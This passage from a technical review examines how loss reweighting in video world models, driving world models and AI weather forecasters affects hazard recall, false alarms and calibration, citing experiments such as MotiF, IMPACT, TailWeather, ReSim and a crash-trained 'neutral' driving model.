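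CAER's extra predictions probably add about 60% to the computation per step, if a prediction without a parameter update takes a third as much computation as a normal step. The comparison gave both methods the same number of steps, so CAER used more computation. However, uniform training had largely leveled off by the end, so running it longer might not have closed the gap.

### Weights from motion

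A simpler approach gives more weight to whatever moves. He, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators*, compare consecutive frames and set each weight to

c^softmax(|x_{i+1} − x_i|),

which ranges from 1 where little changes to at most c where the change is largest. On videos of a robot pushing objects, removing this weight made the model worse even on the ordinary unweighted loss. Their larger gains, in video quality and in the scores of game-playing agents trained on the model, also reflect a new way of feeding actions into it.

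MotiF instead uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. It converts the flow into a motion score m between 0 and 1 and adds a second loss, so that each token's squared error has a total weight of 1 + m². If 3% of a clip moves, that part's share of the weight rises only from 3% to about 6%. Even so, human judges preferred videos from the weighted model in 63% of comparisons with an otherwise identical unweighted one. As reasons, they cited object motion and agreement with the text prompt about twice as often for the weighted model, but overall quality slightly more often for the unweighted one. Raising the maximum weight from 2 to 6 made the results worse.

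Optical flow can miss changes without movement, such as a traffic light turning red. Wu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the compressed frames directly. In a matched test, their weights raised a video-quality score from 83.5 to 85.1 and the share of videos with substantial motion from 61% to 68%. That share was 71% before this training, so the weights recovered some of the motion that further training had lost.

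### Weights from masks and instructions

A segmentation model can outline objects to produce a mask, which marks the pixels to weight more heavily. Wang and colleagues compared masks from SAM 2, a widely used segmentation model, with optical flow. Judges preferred the flow-based version by 59% to 41%, although the masks did better on overall quality. The method chose which objects to outline by how much they moved, so the comparison did not test masks for stationary hazards. A developer could instead outline every pedestrian, moving or not, but would have to decide in advance which kinds of object are dangerous.

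Fang and colleagues object that outside models add computation and pass on their own errors. The added computation for optical flow is modest, at least for MotiF. At the reported 2.1 videos per second, one graphics processor would take about five and a half days to process MotiF's million training videos.

IMPACT, which shares several authors with CAER, uses the robot's instruction to find the important region. For "stack the blue bowl", it looks up which tokens the video model associates with "blue bowl". It then samples eight candidate regions around those tokens, favors the regions with the largest current errors and assigns weights from 1 to 5. Like motion and prediction error, this signal depends on the outcome and can bias the fitted probabilities.

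With the same base model as CAER, IMPACT raised the contact score from 0.667 to 0.752, a much clearer gain than CAER's, but trajectory accuracy fell from 0.401 to 0.366. Favoring regions with large errors didn't improve the contact score, which was 0.755 without that step. On a second base model, the contact score also rose, but trajectory accuracy fell by about a third. More than half of that model's overall gain came from a metric of how much its videos vary between instructions, which doesn't measure whether the videos are correct.

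### Hazards that each signal misses

Suppose a robot arm works under a fixed camera and a person walks toward it. The person's path doesn't depend on the arm's next movement, so an action-effect map gives the person little weight. Fang and colleagues say that such a region carries "no action-conditional risk", since knowing the action doesn't help predict it. But the planner still needs a prediction of where the person will be to choose a safe movement. Motion weights would emphasize the walking person, but not someone standing still within the arm's reach.

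IMPACT would probably miss both, because it prompts a language model to extract objects from the instruction but leave out people and hands unless the instruction names them as the thing to manipulate.

The methods also differ in how little weight they give the tokens they miss. The last column compares the average weight on a missed token with its weight under uniform training, after rescaling each method's weights to average 1.

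| Method | Source of the weights | Hazard it can miss | Weight left on a missed token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAER | Effect of removing the action | Person walking in | As low as 0.1 |
| MotiF | Optical flow | Person standing still, light turning red | About 0.97 if 3% of the clip moves |
| IMPACT | Object named in the instruction, current errors | Anyone or anything not named | About 0.71 |

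CAER can therefore be much worse than no weighting for a hazard that the action doesn't affect. MotiF's emphasis is smaller, so it does almost no harm when it misses a hazard.

When a camera is mounted on a truck driving forward, nearly everything in view shifts, by an amount that depends on the truck's speed and steering. Weighting the scene by motion or by the effects of actions therefore gives some weight to a pedestrian waiting at the curb, but no more than to a lamp post at the same distance.

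A developer could combine the signals by giving each token the larger of its motion and action-effect weights and adding a mask for people who stand still. The developer could also counter rarity by sampling clips of dangerous situations more often, including those that end safely. None of these groups tried such a combination or scored rare hazards separately.

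## Tests on hazards: what is gained and what is lost

Few of the experiments so far scored hazards separately from everything else a model predicts. A proper test of reweighting needs five measurements:

- hazard recall, the share of real hazards that the model predicts
- the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it predicts a hazard
- calibration, the agreement between predicted hazard probabilities and observed frequencies
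- overall error, which shows any damage to ordinary predictions
- decision quality, which shows whether an agent that plans with the model chooses better actions

The weighted and unweighted models also need the same data and the same amount of computation. Otherwise, extra data or longer training could explain the difference.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose 100,000 trucks reach the icy bridge, and 100 of them would crash if they crossed. A crash costs 10,000 and the detour costs 5, as before. One model never predicts a crash and another always does. A third detects some of the ice, so it predicts a crash for 80 of the 100 trucks that would crash and for 1% of the others. Each truck takes the detour if its model predicts a crash.

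| Model | Hazard recall | False-alarm rate | Correct predictions | Average cost per trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never predicts a crash | 0% | 0% | 99.9% | 10 |
| Always predicts a crash | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Detects some ice | 80% | 1% | 99.0% | 2.05 |

The first model is the most accurate and the second has the highest recall, but the third leads to the lowest cost. Of the third model's 1,079 alarms, 999 are false, because safe crossings are far more common than crashes. These false alarms are worth accepting only because the detour has a low cost. If the detour cost 1,000, the third model's average cost would be 12.79, and ignoring the hazard would cost less.

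A developer can also raise recall without improving the model. Suppose a model outputs crash probabilities and a warning system sounds an alarm above 50%. Weighting crashes by 100 multiplies the fitted odds of a crash by 100, which produces the same alarms as the unweighted model with a threshold of about 1%. Weighting has made the model better at recognizing danger only if recall rises at the same false-alarm rate.

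### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models are dynamics models without actions, and forecasters have long measured both average error and performance on extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022, made one to ten days ahead. The table gives the results for heat records.

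| Model | Recall | Share of alarms that were false | Records forecast per record observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES (physics-based) | 53% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 27% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 0.37 |

The ranking depended on the score. HRES generally had the lowest squared error on the occasions when a record occurred. But that score doesn't count false alarms, so a forecaster can improve it by predicting extremes regardless of how likely they are. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. On a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. This second score isn't neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on opposite sides of the record.

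Biegert and colleagues then split the threshold-weighted score into discrimination, which measures how much information the forecasts contain about the outcome, and miscalibration. Discrimination was similar across the models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. HRES therefore has higher recall largely because it forecasts records more often, not because it has better information about when they will happen.

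The AI models forecast too few records because they train on squared or absolute error, which favors the mean or median of the possible outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, that value rarely breaks a record.

### Training weather models on extremes

Weighting the loss toward extremes is an obvious response. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes this for HRRRCast, a regional weather model. More than 90% of its training samples contain only low-intensity weather. The loss weight for rain and radar reflectivity rises smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for rare, intense ones. The weight is capped because unbounded weights can destabilize training or produce unrealistically strong storms. Because the weights depend on the outcome, even a weight of 3 biases the model toward intense weather. A perfectly fitted model would treat a 10% chance of intense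 rain as a 25% chance.

A test with another weather model shows how far average error and hazard detection can diverge. *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026) labeled extreme weather across the world's land areas and added a small correction network to FourCastNet, an existing AI weather model whose parameters stayed fixed. The correction network's loss gave more weight to places and days with more extreme weather.

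The correction reduced the typical error in wind speed by 30–55% in seven-day forecasts, but it made the detection of extremes worse at every lead time, for every hazard and in every test year. The largest drop was 0.45, for extreme wind one day ahead, on an index where a perfect forecast scores 1.

Liu and colleagues did not establish why this happened or train the same correction network without weights. The weights may have helped, but not enough to offset the correction's other effects. The correction may have moved uncertain forecasts toward typical values, which reduces average error but misses more extremes.

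### Emphasizing extremes without inflating them

Some weighted losses keep the true probabilities as the best fit. One is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score,

∫ w(z) · [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind speed is at most z, y is the observed speed, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) depends on the speed z at which the score checks the forecast, not on the speed that occurred.

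Suppose w is 1 above 20 m/s and 0 below. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of exceeding 25 m/s, the score at z = 25 is 0.1² = 0.01 on a calm day and 0.9² = 0.81 on a day that exceeds 25 m/s. The average score includes both calm and stormy days, so it is lowest when the forecast probability is correct.

The choice of w still matters when a model can't represent the truth. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested several losses on forecasts of UK wind speeds, using models that ranged from simple formulas to generative neural networks. They wanted the forecasts to be tail calibrated. This means that the average predicted probability of exceeding a chosen high threshold matches how often wind speeds exceed it, and that when they do, the forecast gives the right distribution of speeds above it.

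None of the standard models met this requirement, and greater flexibility didn't fix the problem. Wessel and colleagues then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the ordinary loss. This could improve calibration for extreme winds, but it made overall calibration and performance worse.

*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in earlier work, where a threshold-weighted loss improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened forecasts of moderate ones. It proposes choosing the weight function by cross-validation, which lets the developer control how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

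### The neutral world model

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is the most direct test on driving hazards. Driving datasets contain very few collisions because human drivers resolve most conflicts in time. A video model trained on this data therefore learns how dangerous situations develop almost entirely from those that ended safely.

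The Wisconsin researchers trained a world model they call neutral on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes, a standard dataset, and 7,939 clips from a collection of dashcam accident videos. Of the clips from accident videos, 6,194 showed crashes and 1,745 showed harmless driving earlier in the same videos. The researchers also repeated every clip of a turn five times, after which crashes made up 41% of the training samples. In part of the training, they added loss weight inside boxes drawn around other road users.

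They compared it with two earlier driving models, Vista and GEM, on 100 accidents held out from training. Each model received the car's recorded path and one frame from shortly before the collision, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a 25-frame video. Human reviewers, who did not know which model had made each video, judged whether it showed a collision.

| Test | Neutral world model | Vista | GEM |
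| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real collisions predicted half a second ahead (100 scenes) | 86% | 9% | 12% |
| False collisions on harmless dashcam clips (50 clips) | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| False collisions on nuScenes (100 clips) | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

When Vista and GEM generated videos without the collision, usually either the car left its given path, for example by stopping early, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other videos, the other road user swerved or vanished.

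Recall improved with no apparent loss in ordinary video quality. On routine driving, the neutral world model scored about as well as or better than both earlier models on three standard measures of how closely generated videos resemble real ones.

### How far to trust the recall and false-alarm figures

The false-collision rate of 8% is 4 clips out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. How much this matters in practice depends on how rare crashes are. If 1 clip in 1,000 ended in a crash, a model with 86% recall and an 8% false-collision rate would predict about 93 false collisions for each crash it predicted correctly. With the same recall and a 1% false-collision rate, it would still predict about 12.

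Neither set of harmless clips was designed to test near misses. The dashcam clips come from before anything abnormal happened in the accident videos, and the nuScenes clips show routine driving. Overprediction is most likely in near misses, because the researchers selected the training crashes by outcome. If 1 in 1,000 comparable situations ends in a crash, raising the share of crashes to 41% multiplies the odds of a crash by about 700. A model that fitted this mixture perfectly would exaggerate the risk wherever a crash and a near miss look alike beforehand.

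The test can't measure that exaggeration because each model generated only one video per input. To measure calibration, the researchers would have to generate many videos of each situation and compare the share showing a collision with how often similar situations really end in one. The comparison would need to include close calls.

The recorded path could also have revealed the collision. The model receives the car's position at four later frames, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start. In the half-second test, all four positions come after the impact, so the path could show the car stopping abruptly. All three models received the same path, but only the neutral world model had trained on crash videos that could teach it to link such a stop with a crash. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would have blurred this clue but not necessarily removed it.

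### Choosing safer actions

Tests of an agent's decisions avoid this problem because the agent cannot see the recorded aftermath when it chooses between planned paths. These tests are also needed because better visual fidelity or prediction accuracy does not necessarily make driving safer, as Zeng and Dong (2026) argue in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*.

For the first decision test, the Wisconsin researchers selected 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each, two driving programs had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The world model being tested generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula scored the videos and paths for safety, progress and comfort. Paths chosen with the neutral world model averaged 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. These averages imply that the neutral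 world model led to the right choice in roughly 77–82% of scenes and Vista in 58–66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Every selected scene had one good path and one bad one, so the test gives little information about ordinary scenes where both paths are safe and a false alarm would cause needless braking.

The second test used a van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials, the researchers picked five moments before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. The choice at each moment was to brake or continue, and the human driver's action counted as correct.

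| Stage | Correct action | Neutral world model | Vista |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the crossing (30 frames) | Continue | 90% | 100% |
| During the crossing (30 frames) | Brake | 100% | 30% |

The neutral world model made three mistakes, all of them decisions to brake at the last selected moment before the dummy started moving. Vista's 21 mistakes would have sent the van toward a pedestrian. Avoiding those is well worth three early stops, at least at this site and at the van's speed of about 2–4 m/s.

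However, neither model controlled the van. The researchers scored choices on recorded frames, and the neutral world model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video. The 60 frames come from only six similar trials, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent situations would.

### Crash footage or loss weights?

The comparison with Vista and GEM can't show whether the loss weights helped, because those earlier models had not trained on this crash footage. The paper reports a version without the extra weight but tests it only on control fidelity, and neither the main paper nor its supplement compares collision recall with and without the weight. In the control test, the researchers specified the movements of another road user in 158 nuScenes scenes and measured how closely the generated object followed them. Generated objects, especially pedestrians, followed the specified movements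 more closely with the extra weight.

The training details suggest that the weight contributed little to recall. Training had two stages, and the researchers used the weight only in the second, when they froze the main video network and trained an added control network. They also switched the weight off for every frame in which the model wasn't given the other road users' positions. The model never had these positions in the collision test, so training with the weight had not directly prepared it for that task.

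The extra weight also appears to be very small. The loss multiplies each element's error by 1 + Ā, where Ā is a map of the boxes, scaled so that the squares of its values sum to 1 over all positions and frames. The compressed clip has 64,000 positions. If the boxes evenly cover 5% of them, Ā is 1/√3,200 at each covered position, which raises the weight from 1 to only about 1.02. The strongly affected tokens in the earlier CAER example had a weight of 7.9.

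Most of the improvement in recall therefore probably comes from the crash footage and its large share of the training samples. To separate those two causes, the researchers would need to train one model with the crash clips at 41% of samples and another with the same clips at a much lower share. They would also need to train a model without the box weight to see whether the weight adds anything.

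### Adding bad driving from a simulator

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) come closer to a controlled comparison in *ReSim*. They trained a driving video model on about 4 million clips of real driving and 88,000 from CARLA, a driving simulator. An expert program drove the car in some of the simulated clips. In others, the car steered and changed speed at random, which produced collisions and off-road driving, both rare in real recordings. They also trained a version without the simulated clips.

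A decision test used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving programs succeeded and the other failed. A separate network estimated each path's reward from the video the world model generated for it.

| Method of choosing a path | NAVSIM score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Always using the better single program | 47.7 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
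| ReSim with simulated clips | 74.1 |
| Always choosing the better path | 94.2 |

The simulated clips account for 4.4 of ReSim's 14.9-point advantage over Vista. The rest comes from other differences between the systems. This is another reason not to attribute the neutral world model's whole advantage to one part of its training.

Accuracy on ordinary driving also improved. On recordings from a dataset that neither version had trained on, adding the simulated clips to training reduced the gap between the requested path and the path in the generated video from 1.18 to 0.86. The gap for real video was 0.58. PROWL and the even sampling of tasks also improved both ordinary and unusual predictions.

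In theory, ReSim's way of adding dangerous driving has an advantage over collecting crash videos. Random steering and speed determine which situations enter the data, and the simulator determines how each one ends. Because this selection depends on the input, it shouldn't inflate the probability of a crash after a given action, as long as simulated crashes happen about as often as real ones would. Yang and colleagues did not test this directly, and they didn't report collision recall, false collisions or calibration.

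### Learning from fewer than five clips

Some hazards are so rare that even a large archive contains only a few examples. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, wanted their driving model to generate a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide most of the truck from behind. They found fewer than five clips of such a truck in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

They fine-tuned a copy of the model for each rare case, drawing half the training samples from the rare clips and half from ordinary driving. If five rare clips make up half the samples and the other half comes from 40,000 ordinary clips, each rare clip appears about 8,000 times as often as an ordinary one. The ordinary half keeps the model from drifting away from normal driving.

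Cheng and colleagues report that even with ordinary clips mixed in, updating all of the model's parameters on so few rare clips can reduce the variety of its videos and weaken its response to other instructions. They therefore froze the original model and trained only small added components, called LoRA adapters, for a few hundred steps. They say this taught the model the rare object while preserving its control over object position, weather and lighting. They give no measurements comparing the adapters with full fine-tuning, or the half-and-half mixture with other proportions.

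One test added generated videos to an object detector's training data. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips alone found 1 of 99 labeled tree-carrying trucks in a test set. Adding 500 generated clips raised this to 69, while a standard detection score on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

This is a large gain in recall with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it is a gain in the detector's performance, not in the world model's predictions of what happens next. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the detector mistook other objects for tree-carrying trucks. They also didn't train a detector that saw the few real clips more often, so the experiment can't show how much better generated examples are than repeated ones.
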